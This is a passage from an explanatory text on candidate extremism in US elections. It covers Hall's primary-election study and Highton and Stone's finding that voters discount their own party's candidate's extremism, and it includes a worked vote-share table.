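The best-known test is Andrew Hall's 2015 study of US House elections. Hall compared parties whose more extreme candidate narrowly won the primary with parties whose more moderate candidate did, and found that the extreme nominees did worse in the general election. Near-ties make this a fair comparison for the same reason the French and Italian thresholds do.

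If voters penalise extreme candidates, it is puzzling that American candidates often take positions far from their constituency's median voter. Highton and Stone (2021), in *Reconciling Candidate Extremism and Spatial Voting*, explain this by how voters weigh their distance from each candidate. The standard model gives the two distances equal weight. Highton and Stone let the weights differ and estimated them from surveys of voters in 150 House races in 2010 and nearly 100 Senate elections between 2010 and 2014.

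Distance here is measured on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. In House races, each extra point of distance between a voter and the other party's candidate multiplied the odds that the voter would support their own party's candidate by about 2.2. Each extra point of distance from their own party's candidate multiplied those odds by 0.9, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The Senate figures were similar, at about 2.1 and 0.85. Voters largely overlook extremism in their own party's candidates, although they punish it in the other party's.

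A rough calculation from their House estimates shows how this changes the penalty. Suppose Democratic voters stand at −1 and Republican voters at 1, with candidates at −2 and 2, and the Democratic candidate then moves to −3. The table leaves out independents, turnout and the advantages of incumbents.

| Democratic share of the vote | Equal numbers of both parties' voters | 65% Democratic voters |
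|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 50% | 63.3% |
| After it, if both distances have equal weight | 47.4% | 60.6% |
| After it, with Highton and Stone's unequal weights | 48.2% | 61.9% |

With unequal weights, almost all of the loss in the evenly divided constituency comes from Republicans who might otherwise have crossed over. The move would lose a tied race there but would not change who wins the safe constituency. Highton and Stone find the same pattern among actual House candidates, who become more moderate as their party's advantage in the constituency shrinks.

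Extreme nominees may also affect who votes. Highton and Stone cite a 2018 study by Hall and Daniel Thompson, which found that extreme candidates bring out the other party's voters more than their own. This effect, which is not included in the table, would add to the penalty in close races.

The penalty for extreme candidates therefore varies by constituency, and an average over all elections can hide both cases where it decides the result and cases where it hardly matters. It restrains them least where one party dominates, because the primary there usually decides who takes office, and several candidates may split the primary vote.
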